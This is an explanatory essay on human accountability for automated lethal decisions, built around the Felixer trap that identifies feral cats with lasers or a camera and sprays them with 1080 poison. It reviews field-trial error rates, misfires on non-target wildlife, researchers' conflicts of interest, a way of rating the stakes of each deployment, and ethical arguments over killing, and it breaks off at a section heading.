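# Human accountability for high-stakes automated decisions: animals killed on a classifier's output

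## What it means for a classifier to make a lethal decision

Some machines detect an animal, identify it with software and kill it without a person approving each kill. Conservation workers in Australia use one such machine, a trap called the Felixer, which squirts poison gel at feral cats. As with automated decisions about people in medicine, welfare and war, someone has to decide how closely people should check the software when mistakes are grave, and who has to answer for those mistakes afterwards.

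In Sturt National Park, in the desert of far north-western New South Wales, researchers caught a feral cat, sedated it, fitted a satellite collar and let it go. Two days later it walked past a Felixer trap, which photographed it and fired without anyone looking at the picture first. The researchers found the cat's body about 250 metres away, with pink dye from the gel on its right side. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) includes photographs of the cat under anaesthetic, in front of the trap, and dead.

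### From the sensor to the shot

*Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes the firing sequence for the version of the trap that uses only laser rangefinders. Four beams cross the animal's path. To trigger the trap, the animal has to break two of them at once, at roughly a cat's walking pace, without touching a higher beam (which rules out people and upright kangaroos) or a lower one (which rules out short-legged animals such as wombats). The software takes 150 milliseconds to check this, the trigger takes less than 40 more, and the gel flies at 60 metres a second towards an animal at most four metres away, so the whole sequence takes about a quarter of a second.

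Software of this kind is a classifier, which assigns an input, such as a camera image or a pattern of broken beams, to a category. Most classifiers built by machine learning also produce a score for how likely the category is, and somebody has to pick a firing threshold, the score above which the device acts. The laser-only trap uses a set of limits instead of a single score. Its designers defined a target as anything between 230 and 460 millimetres tall and more than 250 millimetres long, with more than 60 millimetres of clearance under the belly. Newer models add a camera and image-recognition software.

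So no person decided anything in that quarter of a second, but people had made many decisions beforehand, and working backwards from the shot reveals most of them.

The last human act was to arm the trap. This is a release decision, in which a person lets a system act on its own at a given place, for a given time, under given settings. Under the Australian guidance in *Feral cat management tool*, only a trained and authorised person may load the poison, with the landholder's permission, after warning the neighbours, and after at least two weeks in which the trap only takes photographs. If the software wrongly labels more than 0.5% of the off-target animals as targets in that time, the trap must stay unarmed.

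Before that, someone chose where to put the trap. A rangefinder cannot tell a feral cat from a pet, so Read and colleagues put no trap within five kilometres of a house. Much smaller choices also matter. In their trials, one uncleared rock blocked the bottom beam at a single site and caused most of the misclassifications of wallabies as cats. The anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, describes a ranger in the Queensland rainforest dragging a shovel over the earth again and again until the ground in front of the trap was level.

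The traps' sensitivity was also a choice, and at Sturt the state's National Parks and Wildlife Service, not the people running the traps, had the final say on it. The laser models had a "conservative" mode and a looser "standard" one. For the first 24 months the Service allowed only the conservative mode, in which the traps fired at about a fifth of the cats that passed. Standard mode doubled that share but also led to more shots at kangaroos.

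The designers of the laser version based its limits for what counts as a cat on pen trials of earlier prototypes. The camera version learns from images, and Reardon-Smith found that rangers and ecologists have to retrain it in each new landscape, generally over several months in camera-only mode. "Everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm," one national parks employee complained. The manufacturer issued eleven firmware upgrades during the Sturt trial, some of which changed how the traps distinguished targets from non-targets.

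All of this depends on the decision to let people kill cats here. At Sturt, the national pesticide regulator, the park service and a university animal ethics committee each gave permission.

Saying that a classifier makes a lethal decision means only that no person's judgement comes between the software's output and the dose.

### Hits, misses and misfires

A target is the kind of animal the operators mean to kill. A non-target is anything else that comes past, which in the desert includes cars and tumbleweed. Suppose 1,000 animals walk past an armed trap and 50 of them are cats.

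| | Trap fires | Trap does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats (targets) | 30 hits | 20 false negatives | 50 |
| Other animals (non-targets) | 10 false positives | 940 correct passes | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a target that the classifier labels as a non-target, and a false positive is a non-target that it labels as a target. Once the trap holds poison, a false positive becomes a misfire, which here means a lethal action against a non-target. (Pedler and colleagues use "misfire" for a mechanical fault.) In photo-only mode, the same error does not harm the animal.

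The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the classifier wrongly labels as targets, here 10 out of 950, or about 1%. Precision is the share of lethal actions that hit a real target, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all animals that the classifier labels correctly, here 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. Someone given only the accuracy would not guess that one in four of the trap's shots that night hit the wrong animal. This happens because non-targets greatly outnumber targets, so even a low false positive rate produces many wrong shots relative to hits. If only 5 of the 1,000 animals were cats, the same error rates would give 3 hits and about 10 wrong shots.

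This is why Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, want ecologists to report precision and recall (the share of real targets that the classifier catches, 60% in the table) as well as accuracy. They also want performance thresholds set in advance, based on the risk acceptable for each decision, because the two kinds of error seldom do equal harm. A cat that the trap misses may return the next day, but it may eat a rare animal before then.

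The real figures from Sturt are much better than the invented ones. In 17,425 detections, the traps fired 304 times, at 292 cats, one fox (also a target), nine kangaroos, a tumbleweed and a greater bilby, a threatened marsupial. The false positive rate was about 0.07% and the precision about 96%. The traps did not fire at 852 of the 1,144 cats that passed. The software blocks a shot when a cat's angle or speed makes the gel likely to miss, so some of these were not recognition errors.

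### Whether it is a cat, and whether it should die

Even if the classifier never made a mistake and killed only cats, it would still be an open question whether each cat ought to have died.

Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, distinguish harm that people intend and the law allows from harm that a machine causes by mistake. The collared cat was killed intentionally, while the bilby was shot at by mistake. Better sensors reduce the mistakes but don't justify the intended killings. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, hold that damaging an animal's welfare always requires a good moral reason, and observe that people disagree about whether conservation justifies poisoning animals in large numbers with the help of AI.

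That disagreement is partly about values, which a better camera will not settle, and partly about facts that concern the whole landscape rather than the animal in front of the camera. Reardon-Smith points out that clearing every cat from a fenced area plainly helps native species, but the benefit is less certain where a programme leaves the number of cats much the same. After a trial in Western Australian forests in 2025 and 2026, Manda Page suggested in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that removing resident cats might let neighbouring cats or foxes move in. If that happens, a trap could identify every cat correctly and still do little to protect native species.

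Sturt clearly illustrates the difference between identifying a cat and deciding whether to kill it. Managers want no cats inside the park's fenced havens. In the neighbouring 10,400-hectare "wild training zone", they want a low level of cat predation so that the reintroduced native animals evolve better defences. A cat looks the same on both sides of the fence, so the software should label it the same way. Whether it should be killed depends on which side it is on and, in the training zone, presumably on how many other cats are there.

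The trap's software only classifies whether an animal is a cat. People have to decide whether a cat should die, and they have to make that decision for every cat that will come past, before they arm the trap and without seeing the animals.

### Who has to explain

If people made those decisions, people can be asked about them. The usual definition of accountability comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a damaged reputation. The consequences need not follow, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

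The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some things that often pass for accountability. Publishing the trap's data is not enough, because it gives a forum information but does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. Consulting the neighbours beforehand does not count either, because Bovens means an account that the actor gives afterwards. The trap itself cannot be the actor. The photograph, time and location it stores for each firing are useful evidence, but a machine cannot justify its conduct or suffer consequences.

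The bilby's case helps to distinguish accountability from causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. The bilby walked past a trap in standard mode, on ground that staff had dragged smooth to look for cat tracks, and the trap fired. It probably survived, since by Pedler and colleagues' figures an average adult would have to swallow one and a half cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of the animals that take it. Causal responsibility concerns what led to the shot, and the candidates include the smoothed ground, the choice of mode and the limits that the designers wrote. Blame also requires that somebody did wrong and was in a position to know better, and dragging a track for footprints is ordinary fieldwork. Legal liability depends on who must pay or take a penalty under a statute or permit, and a person can be liable without being much to blame.

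Accountability can be in place while all three of those remain unsettled. The researchers at Sturt held permissions from several bodies, any of which could presumably have demanded an explanation for the bilby and tightened the conditions of its permission. *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (Bovens, 2007) notes that Dutch has separate words for responsibility (*verantwoordelijkheid*) and giving an account (*verantwoording*). The distinction matters most when a machine does harm and no person seems fairly to blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. Even then, somebody can owe an explanation, provided that the duty to give one was clear before the trap was armed.

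### When a task is critical

Most automated sorting does not need such safeguards. If a spam filter misfiles a message, the recipient can move it to the right folder. A task becomes critical when a mistake causes grave, irreversible harm to someone who cannot contest the decision.

Lethal control of animals fits that description, though people dispute how serious the harm is. Coghlan and Parker report that some thinkers deny that death in itself harms an animal, perhaps because animals have no desires about the future for death to frustrate. Others reply that death takes away whatever good the animal had ahead of it. This dispute matters less for misfires, because even someone who takes the first view can object to a painful death, the loss of a breeding bilby from a small population, or the poisoning of somebody's dog.

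A trap could kill a pet dog by mistake. When Read and colleagues walked pet dogs past a trap in photo-only mode, it labelled 2 of 25 passes as targets, and one of the two dogs was a pug about the size of a cat. A pug's owner will complain if it is killed, and a person whom a computer refuses a welfare payment can often appeal, but a bilby's death will go unchallenged unless someone happens to go through the photographs and is willing to take the matter up.

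In case-by-case review, a person approves or refuses each action before it happens. A careful reviewer would have spared the bilby. But the Sturt trial ran for 4,642 trap-nights, and someone would have had to watch a screen for all of them. A cat also would not stay in front of the nozzle while the reviewer decided. A release decision requires a person's attention only once and leaves every later shot to the software. Many levels of review are possible between these two, and the right one for a given system should depend on how much is at stake.

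## A trap that identifies and poisons feral cats

Feral cats prefer live prey and often ignore poisoned meat unless they are hungry. They also groom compulsively, so the Felixer puts the poison on the cat's fur, and the cat licks it off. John Read, an ecologist at the University of Adelaide, founded and runs Thylation, which develops the trap and leases it to land managers.

The poison is sodium fluoroacetate, usually called 1080, which the body converts into a compound that stops cells from producing energy. Early traps fired 12 milligrams at a time. Current ones fire 8, about five times the dose that kills half of the average-sized cats that swallow it. A trap can hold 20 sealed cartridges, though the national pesticide regulator normally allows only 10 at a time. The trap can also play recorded bird calls or the cries of other cats to lure animals within range.

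### Lasers, then a camera

The laser version identifies a cat by its outline, its speed and the angle at which it walks past. The four beams measure the outline. The software measures speed by timing how long the animal takes to get from the first upper beam to the second. Most of the cats and foxes that Read and colleagues recorded took between 250 and 600 milliseconds, while kangaroos and wallabies were usually slower or faster. The angle matters because the gel has to land on the animal's side. Both beams must therefore detect the animal at distances within 300 millimetres of each other, so a cat that crosses at a steep slant does not set off the trap. If something tall breaks the top beam, the trap shuts down for about a minute in case the animal then crouches.

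A walking cat of ordinary size meets these rules, but so does anything else with the same outline and pace, because a rangefinder doesn't record fur or facial features.

In the newer version, model 3.2, the camera and its image-recognition software work together with the lasers. *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control* (Chambers, Wayne and colleagues, 2023) calls the trap's method a "proprietary algorithm". A land manager presumably cannot inspect the algorithm and has to judge the trap by the photographs of what it shot or would have shot.

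On the laser models, the conservative setting adds checks of an animal's height, speed and leg movements that the standard setting doesn't make. The manufacturer recommends the conservative setting where there are many other animals. The software classifies animals the same way whether the trap is armed or in photo-only mode.

### The trials

Read and colleagues ran the first field test, with four traps at each of five places in South Australia for 50 to 120 days. The traps recorded 1,335 events. The traps labelled all five foxes and 82% of the 66 cats as targets, and none of the 269 people or 226 vehicles. They also labelled 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies (a small relative of the kangaroo) and 8 of 189 kangaroos as targets. Those mistakes hurt no animals because the traps were in photo-only mode. Some of the kangaroos had crouched below the top beam and moved slowly across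 the other beams. Of the 12 cats the traps missed, six had walked past at an angle, five had passed where sloping ground blocked the bottom beam, and one was too small.

In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) tested whether armed traps could reduce a cat population. They put 20 traps for six weeks in a fenced desert paddock of 26 square kilometres that held about 48 cats. They had decided beforehand that the traps would pass if they fired at more than 60% of passing cats and fewer than 5% of non-targets. The traps fired at 33 of 43 cats and none of 1,024 non-targets. About 17 cats were left at the end, while cat activity in a neighbouring paddock without traps hardly changed.

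The fall in cat numbers is convincing, though the fence helped by keeping new cats out. The perfect record on non-targets is less impressive than it looks. Nearly half of those 1,024 passes were vehicles, people or things the researchers could not identify, and most of the rest were birds and burrowing bettongs, which are small marsupials. The traps recorded no kangaroos or wallabies, the wild animals that had caused most of the trouble in the earlier trial.

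Tasmania provided a harder test because it has native predators about the size of a cat. In *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) ran laser traps in photo-only mode at nine field sites and two wildlife parks there, and at one reserve in New South Wales. They expected the traps to mistake some quolls for cats, since quolls are spotted marsupial hunters that resemble cats in size and shape. The traps labelled only one of 507 spotted-tailed quolls as a target, and none of 154 eastern quolls. Quolls have short legs and tend to run past the traps, whereas cats walk.

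The traps misidentified Tasmanian devils much more often, labelling them as targets in 23% of 528 passes, about half the rate for cats. Devils match cats in build and gait, and a contagious facial cancer has made them endangered. Almost all the data came from the looser setting, which the study calls "aggressive", and there were too few passes in conservative mode to show whether it would have spared them. Rickards and colleagues advised considering the trap for places without devils, such as some offshore islands. The traps also mislabelled wombats (12% of 25 passes) and eastern grey kangaroos (about 7% of 45), but those samples were too small to rely on.

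Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (*Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, 2023) compared the two settings on a much larger scale in the forests of south-western Australia. They used the laser model, first in photo-only mode and then armed, with up to eight traps in each of four areas of about 14,000 hectares. In conservative mode the traps wrongly labelled one animal in 4,296 detections. In standard mode they wrongly labelled 28 in 3,733, including 18 woylies, a critically endangered bettong. Seven of the 28 errors were misfires, because the traps were armed at the time.

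The armed traps did fire at a larger share of the cats they detected in standard mode (42%) than in conservative mode (31%). Individual cats often pass a trap more than once, giving it more chances to fire. According to a summary by the state conservation department, DBCA, the traps eventually fired at every cat known to have passed one in standard mode, and at between 33% and 68% in conservative mode.

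Killing the cats that walked past did not reliably lower the number of cats in the forest. Changes in average daily detections ranged from a 49% fall to a 4% rise, and only one of the four areas had a significant drop compared with an untreated area. Wayne and colleagues suspect that new cats moved in quickly. Page, who heads a regional body that supported the trial, mentions only the reduction of "up to 49%" in her article for the public.

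In the longest of these trials of armed traps, at Sturt, Pedler and colleagues ran up to nine traps over 30 months, first around the outside of the fenced havens, then in the wild training zone, and twice inside a haven to remove a single intruding cat. The traps fired at 11 non-target animals, nine of which were kangaroos moving slowly on all fours. They fired at 4 of 979 passing kangaroos (0.41%) in conservative mode and 5 of 222 (2.25%) in standard mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the western forests, but its size is uncertain because it is based on only nine shots.

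The camera version fired at 44% of 123 cats, a slightly higher share than the laser version in standard mode, and had no misfires in 601 trap-nights. The lack of misfires is promising but far from conclusive, since at the laser models' rate one would expect only one or two in that time.

A shot did not always kill the cat. Traps fired at collared cats nine times and killed six. Among the 190 cats fired at in the training zone, the researchers knew of 24 that survived, 18 of them because someone had loaded too few cartridges, so the trap made a loud noise but released no gel. One collared male that survived such a misfire lived near the traps for another nine months, and no trap photographed him again.

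Cat activity inside the training zone was less than half that outside it, at 19 detections per 100 camera-nights compared with 46. Pedler and colleagues are cautious about this result because they compared one treated area with one adjacent untreated area, and the two may have differed for other reasons. The cost per cat was close to that of hiring a professional shooter.

### Who ran the trials

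People with a stake in the trap took part in most of this research. Read, Thylation's chief executive, is also a shareholder. He is an author of the two South Australian trials, the Tasmanian study and the Sturt trial, and he reviewed the report on the western forests. Katherine Moseby led the fenced-paddock trial and is an author of the first field test and the Sturt paper. She holds shares in Thylation through Ecological Horizons, the company that invented and patented the trap. One author of the 2019 paper worked for Applidyne, the engineering firm that built the trap.

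Most of the papers disclose these ties. The Sturt paper explains that Read and Moseby helped design the study and prepare the manuscript but did not collect or analyse the trap data or have final control of the text. The paper by Moseby and colleagues declares no conflicts of interest, although its acknowledgements mention that Applidyne made the traps under Read's direction.

None of this shows that the counts are wrong. The result least favourable to the trap, on Tasmanian devils, comes from a paper Read co-wrote, and anyone can download the Sturt data and check the totals. But a recount cannot correct for the choice of where to test a trap and on which setting, and those choices matter a good deal here. The same kind of trap scored perfectly in a desert paddock but mistook almost a quarter of passing devils for targets.

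### Misfires outside the desert

The trap's designers first built it for the arid zone. When rangers and ecologists took the laser version to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of north Queensland, it began firing at the wrong animals. Reardon-Smith lists koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. She gives no counts, so we cannot calculate a rate to compare with the Sturt percentages, but her list shows how the rules fail. Read and colleagues had added the bottom beam to exclude short-legged animals, including koalas. The bush turkeys are less surprising, because the trap had often mistaken poultry for cats in its first field test.

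Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that, over six weeks on one farm, six armed traps fired at 13 of 20 cats and at none of more than 1,300 other animals. That is a small sample of the island, and it did not guarantee the same result elsewhere. The manufacturer's national records, which Rickards and colleagues cite, show that the traps labelled 1.6% of about 8,400 kangaroos and 1.6% of about 11,500 wallabies as targets in the period to March 2022. The kangaroo rate is about four times the conservative rate at Sturt.

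The manufacturer added the camera to address these errors. The national guidance in *Feral cat management tool* warns that the old units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas, small dogs, and large ground birds such as the threatened malleefowl, and advises that the new units, together with the photo-only period, reduce the risk significantly. Lambs may still be a problem. In *Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study*, Bettink, Townsend and Durack (2023) tested traps on farms and reserves around Dryandra Woodland, in Western Australia. They ran the traps, which they describe as having AI cameras, in photo-only mode on the conservative setting. The traps made no errors with 26 native species, but in a pilot, a trap deliberately placed where lambs would walk past recorded 8 lambs as targets out of 683 sheep detections. Bettink and colleagues advise farmers to fence lambs away from the traps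 or use the traps at another time of year.

Use of the camera version has grown faster than the published evidence about it. *Indigenous rangers use AI to tackle feral cats in Australia's desert* (National Indigenous Times, January 2026) reported that Aboriginal ranger groups were increasingly using this version. The follow-up trial in the western forests ran for just over a year across 2025 and 2026, with more traps than the first trial, placed using lessons from it. Page reports that cat activity fell, but she doesn't give the size of the fall or the number of misfires, and scientists were still analysing the data when she wrote.

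### What happens to an animal hit by mistake

A misfire kills only if the animal licks off the gel and swallows a large enough dose. 1080 occurs naturally in some Australian plants, and animals whose ancestors lived among those plants can tolerate far more of it than cats or dogs can. The table shows roughly how many cartridges' worth of 1080, at 8 milligrams each, an animal would have to swallow to reach the dose that kills half the animals of its kind given it.

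| Animal | Weight | Cartridges | Dose figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral cat | 4.4 kg | 0.2 | Wayne and colleagues |
| Dingo or wild dog | 14.5 kg | 0.2 | Wayne and colleagues |
| Tammar wallaby (South Australian figures) | 6 kg | under 0.5 | Read and colleagues |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 25 kg | 0.9 | Rickards and colleagues |
| Young Tasmanian devil | 2.5 kg | 1.3 | Rickards and colleagues |
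| Tammar wallaby (Western Australian figures) | 7 kg | 8 | Wayne and colleagues |
| Red kangaroo | 25 kg | 10 | Pedler and colleagues |
| Woylie | 1.35 kg | 19 | Wayne and colleagues |

So the woylies in the western forests and the red kangaroos at Sturt were probably in little danger from a single shot, but an eastern grey kangaroo of the same weight as a red one could die from it. The two rows for tammar wallabies presumably differ so much because the western animals evolved among more of the poisonous plants. Moving a trap from one state to another can therefore turn a harmless error into a fatal one, even if the software doesn't make the error more often.

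An animal that survives may still suffer. Rickards and colleagues list retching, seizures, lethargy and harm to young in the pouch among the possible effects of a smaller dose on devils, though they expect the symptoms to be short-lived. Most of the animals that the traps hit are cats, so how much a dying cat suffers also matters. Read and colleagues chose 1080 partly because earlier work had described cats dying of it without apparent pain. The two cats they filmed in a pen lay down and did not move again, but two is a small sample. At Sturt, the collared cats for which the researchers had timings stopped moving between one and a half and seven hours after the shot.

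### The work of running an "autonomous" trap

People who use the trap do a great deal of work to keep it accurate, and Reardon-Smith argues that it does not take them out of the loop. She describes how the ranger who levelled the ground in front of his trap also fitted a bigger solar panel and battery, because little light reaches a rainforest floor. He built an aluminium stand to keep the trap steady in the mud. When heavy rain splashed dirt over the camera and sensors, he put the trap on a large piece of artificial grass. On a South Australian island, she photographed an ecologist going through the trap's pictures on a screen.

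This work affects which animals the trap shoots. The software compares each animal with a cat walking on flat ground at a known height, so a tilted stand or a muddy lens changes the measurements. Retraining the image-recognition software for months in photo-only mode also affects which animals are shot, because its earlier training data contained few or no examples of some local animals.

A trap's location also affects how many cats it encounters. At Sturt, traps along the fences around the havens fired at 10.5 cats per 100 trap-nights, compared with 2.0 on tracks away from the fences. In the western forests, Wayne and colleagues could not always use the best places for targeting cats because they put security and human safety first. They set traps only on minor tracks that they could close to the public, and locked each trap to a tree or another fixed object.

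At Sturt, the three models were out of action 15% to 18% of the time on average, and the researchers had to send every unit back to the manufacturer at least once. Hall (2023), reporting on the trap's use by the conservation organisation Bush Heritage Australia, wrote that the risk assessment and permits required twelve months.

People give the trap all this attention before and between shots. The ecologist at the screen can find a misfire afterwards and move the trap or change its setting, but cannot retrieve the gel it has already fired.

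### Pets and feral cats

Feral cats and pet cats are the same species and look alike. A feral cat is one that lives independently of people, which a photograph of a cat walking past will not reliably show. More training images would not solve this, because the difference is in how the cat lives. A person checking the same photograph might notice a collar, but would otherwise be guessing too.

Read and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping the traps well away from houses. That works in a desert reserve but not on farmland. Around Dryandra, the traps recorded 826 passes by at least 36 cats and perhaps as many as 70. Many of the cats gathered around sheds and other farm buildings, and Bettink and colleagues recommend putting traps there. But many farmers say they keep cats around their sheds to control rats and mice. Farmers may disagree about whether such a cat is feral, and somebody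 has to decide before arming a trap beside the shed.

The technical safeguard for pets is a Bluetooth tag on the collar. When a tag comes within 30 metres, the trap switches itself off for one minute. Bettink and colleagues tested the tags on two pet cats and several dogs. The software labelled the tagged cats as targets ten times, and the tag blocked the trap every time. The trial could not show how well the tags protect dogs, because the software never labelled a dog as a target, whether or not it wore a tag.

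During the trial, one of the two cats lost its collar and tag. The trap's software had not learned to recognise that cat as a pet, so the cat became a target again. In effect, a tag system treats every cat without a working tag as feral. It protects a pet only if the owner knows about the trap, obtains a tag and notices when it falls off, so warning the neighbours is part of the safety system. Bettink and colleagues conclude that owners should keep their cats in enclosures.

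### What people decide and what the machine decides

Before the trap is live, and again whenever they visit it, people decide:

- whether cats should die in this place, and whether that includes the ones around the farm sheds;
- where the trap stands, which way it faces and how level the ground is;
- which setting and software version it runs, and which local images go into its training;
- whether its photo-only record is good enough to arm it there, given how well the local animals tolerate 1080;
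- how many cartridges to load, and when to disarm or move the trap, for example at lambing time;
- whom to warn, and which pets wear a tag.

For each animal that passes, with nobody watching, the machine decides:

- whether something is within range;
- whether its outline, pace and angle match those of a cat or fox and, on the newer model, whether its picture does;
- whether a tag nearby should block the shot;
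- whether to fire.

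## Rating how much is at stake

Whoever arms a trap needs to judge how much harm its shots could do before choosing how closely people should check them. They need to judge each deployment separately, meaning a device on a given setting in a given place and season. The rarest animal to pass the same trap may be a red kangaroo in one reserve and an endangered marsupial in the next.

The rating can be rough. Low, medium, high and very high are enough to compare deployments, and some governments use similar scales for automated decisions about people. A rater can work in five steps:

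1. List the animals and people likely to come within range, and estimate how many will.
2. Rate the worst mistake that is reasonably likely, considering its severity, whether anyone could reverse it, how rare the victim is, and whether the victim could be a person or a pet.
3. Raise the rating if the device will make a great many decisions.
4. Rate a correct kill separately, as if the classifier never made mistakes.
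5. Compare the result with the alternatives, including doing nothing.

In the second step, the rater should keep the highest score instead of averaging the scores. Suppose a mistake could kill a breeding female from a tiny population in a reserve that people never visit. Averaging would lower the rating to medium, even though the absence of people doesn't reduce the harm to that population.

### What a mistake would cost

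Severity depends on the animal as well as the method of killing. If the method is poison, a rater needs to know how well the local species tolerate it. Severity also includes suffering before death and effects on other animals. Coghlan and Parker count the distress of surviving group members among these effects, and a female that is killed may leave dependent young.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on the device's design. If a cage traps the wrong animal, someone can release it the next morning, but the poison 1080 has no reliable antidote. A large population can replace a lost animal by breeding, but a very small one may not recover.

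The number of decisions matters because small error rates add up. At Sturt, the traps fired at ten animals by mistake in 4,642 trap-nights. At that rate, a hundred traps would mistakenly fire at about 80 animals a year. Software errors also tend to repeat. A tired shooter makes one mistake at a time, but one bad update could cause misfires in many reserves at once because every trap with the same firmware has the same weaknesses.

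A rater listing the animals that might be hit by mistake should include rare visitors as well as common ones. A threatened animal that walks by once a month may not appear in a two-week photo-only period, so the rater should also use wildlife surveys and local knowledge.

Rarity raises the stakes for anyone who cares about species, because losing one breeding female out of 30 threatens a species much more than losing one out of 30,000. But Coghlan and Parker define harm as happening to individual animals, and on that definition a bilby doesn't lose more by dying than a kangaroo does. Two careful raters can therefore agree on every fact about a misfire and still score it differently.

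The stakes are higher near people because a device could injure them or kill their pets. Sensors may reliably exclude people, but they cannot tell a pet cat from a feral one, so a rater should assume that some of the animals correctly identified as cats near houses will be pets.

### Alternatives and the harm of not acting

A misfire is just as bad for the animal when the manager had no better option. The alternatives and the harm of not acting matter instead for deciding whether the risk is worth taking and how much delay is tolerable while a person checks.

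The trap should be compared with what the manager would do without it. A professional shooter looks at each animal before firing, so replacing the shooter with a trap removes that check. At Sturt, the two methods cost about the same per cat. Any animal that finds poisoned meat can eat it, so replacing baiting with the trap may well reduce the danger to other species.

Doing nothing can also be very harmful. Australia has lost about 40 mammal species since European colonisation, and the Biodiversity Council's *Cats and foxes did it* (2026) gives the view of 25 scientists that these two predators were the main cause of most of the losses. The ecologists Wallach and Lundgren had concluded in 2025 that people had accepted this theory on little evidence. The Australian National University's *Yes, feral cats and foxes really have driven many Australian mammals to extinction* summarises their three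 tests. If cats and foxes caused the extinctions, people should have last recorded each lost species after the predators arrived, native mammals should increase when managers kill predators, and native mammals should be fewer where predators are abundant.

The first test relies on patchy historical records, and a species can survive long after its last recorded sighting. In their rebuttal, Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026) defend the view that most specialists hold. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. The rebuttal's co-authors include Moseby and Read, who have a stake in the trap, and Wallach is a leading opponent of killing animals for conservation.

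Even so, a rater needs to know whether killing cats at a particular site will save native animals there. It very probably will inside a fenced haven, but it is much less certain that leaving the traps unarmed in the western forests would do harm.

### Does a correct kill count?

If only mistaken kills matter, the stakes shrink as the classifier improves, and a perfect trap would hardly need watching. If the target animal's death and suffering also count, the decision to kill it would be grave even with a perfect classifier.

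The traps at Sturt fired at 293 targets, which were cats and foxes, and at ten other animals. If shooting a target counts for even a thirtieth as much as shooting the wrong animal, the correct shots did about as much harm in total as the mistakes. They may have done more, because a single dose is far more dangerous to a cat than to a red kangaroo.

#### The case for killing

*Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* (2025), a review by wildlife scientists and philosophers, covers eight ethical theories. Its argument from consequences runs:

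1. People should act to minimise suffering while maintaining or increasing the wellbeing of sentient creatures, meaning those that can feel.
2. Killing some animals does this in some situations.
3. So people may kill animals in those situations.

The second premise is the contentious one, as the review acknowledges. A feral cat fits it only if the cat is about to kill other animals and no new cat would take its place. The prey it would have eaten must also go on to live reasonably well, which is hard to establish for small wild animals. The answer also depends on which animals one counts, and the review concedes that subjective judgement can push this kind of calculation towards almost any result.

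Another argument is based on the philosopher Tom Regan's "miniride" principle. Regan held that animals have a right to life, but the principle allows people to override the rights of a few to protect the rights of many when everyone affected would suffer equal harm. In his example, 51 miners are trapped and one must die for the others to live. The review applies the principle to islands where killing a small number of rats saves many ground-nesting seabirds. The comparison is strongest there, because the sea keeps new rats out and the killing can end. It is weaker in an open forest, where managers may have to kill cats indefinitely and cannot say how many animals each death saves.

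The argument closest to what many conservationists believe is that people should support the health of ecosystems, that killing animals sometimes does so, and that killing is permissible in those cases. Regan objected that this reasoning would also justify killing people who damage the environment. Defenders reply that duties to ecosystems do not override everything else, and in particular do not override human rights. That reply avoids the conclusion about people, but defenders still need to explain why an individual human's interests can limit what we do for an ecosystem when an individual cat's cannot.

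#### The case for counting the target

The animal ethicists' argument, as one can assemble it from Coghlan and Parker, has a more modest conclusion:

1. If a creature can suffer, its interests matter for its own sake.
2. Cats can suffer.
3. Poisoning a cat damages its interest in avoiding suffering, and probably its interest in staying alive.
4. So a correct kill does harm that somebody has to justify.

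Philosophers often defend the first premise by pointing to humans whose mental abilities are no greater than those of some animals, for example because of severe cognitive impairment. We think their suffering matters, so consistency requires us to care about similar suffering in animals. Social contract theorists can reject the premise because they derive moral rules from what rational, self-interested people would agree to, and animals cannot take part in such an agreement. But some humans cannot take part either, so the same reasoning would exclude them too, which many people will not accept.

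The second premise is hard to dispute for a mammal. A group of scientists declared in 2012 that mammals, birds and octopuses have the neurological equipment for consciousness.

The third premise raises the disputed question of whether death itself harms an animal, and the answer depends on what makes a life go well. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, may count the loss of the cat's future pleasures as a harm. Others also value health, play and control over one's surroundings for their own sake, and death ends all of these. The 2025 review replies that killing need not involve suffering, citing an unexpected gunshot to the head. That may be true of a good shot, but the poisoned cats at Sturt took hours to stop moving.

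A different objection comes from care ethics, which bases strong obligations on relationships of care. People have such relationships with their pets and generally not with feral cats. Killing a pet seems worse mainly because it destroys such a relationship, though a poisoned stray can suffer just as much.

The harm needs a justification, but there may be one. The compassionate conservation movement demands more than a justification. Hayward, Callen, Moseby, Read, Wayne and colleagues (2019), who criticise the movement in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation*, list its four tenets as doing no harm, valuing individuals, including all individual animals in that concern, and coexisting peacefully. On the other side, Wallach, Batavia, Coghlan and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, argue for compassion towards all sentient beings.

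The critics' best reply is that a compassionate person sometimes has to kill. A manager who refuses to shoot one cat that is killing off a colony of bilbies may be putting their own clear conscience ahead of the bilbies' lives. Someone who opposes killing can answer that people are more responsible for harm they inflict than for harm they fail to prevent. That distinction is common in ethics, but less convincing here because people brought cats to Australia.

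This dispute is mostly about whether the killing is justified. Conservationists who defend it by pointing to the native animals it saves already treat the cat's death as a harm, because otherwise there would be nothing to outweigh. Apart from those who deny animals any moral standing, people on both sides therefore have reason to rate the stakes of a correct kill above zero, though they will disagree about how far above. Checking the photographs for misidentified animals does not reduce this part of the stakes, so the earlier decision to kill cats in that place at all also needs scrutiny.

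### What conservation guidance asks for

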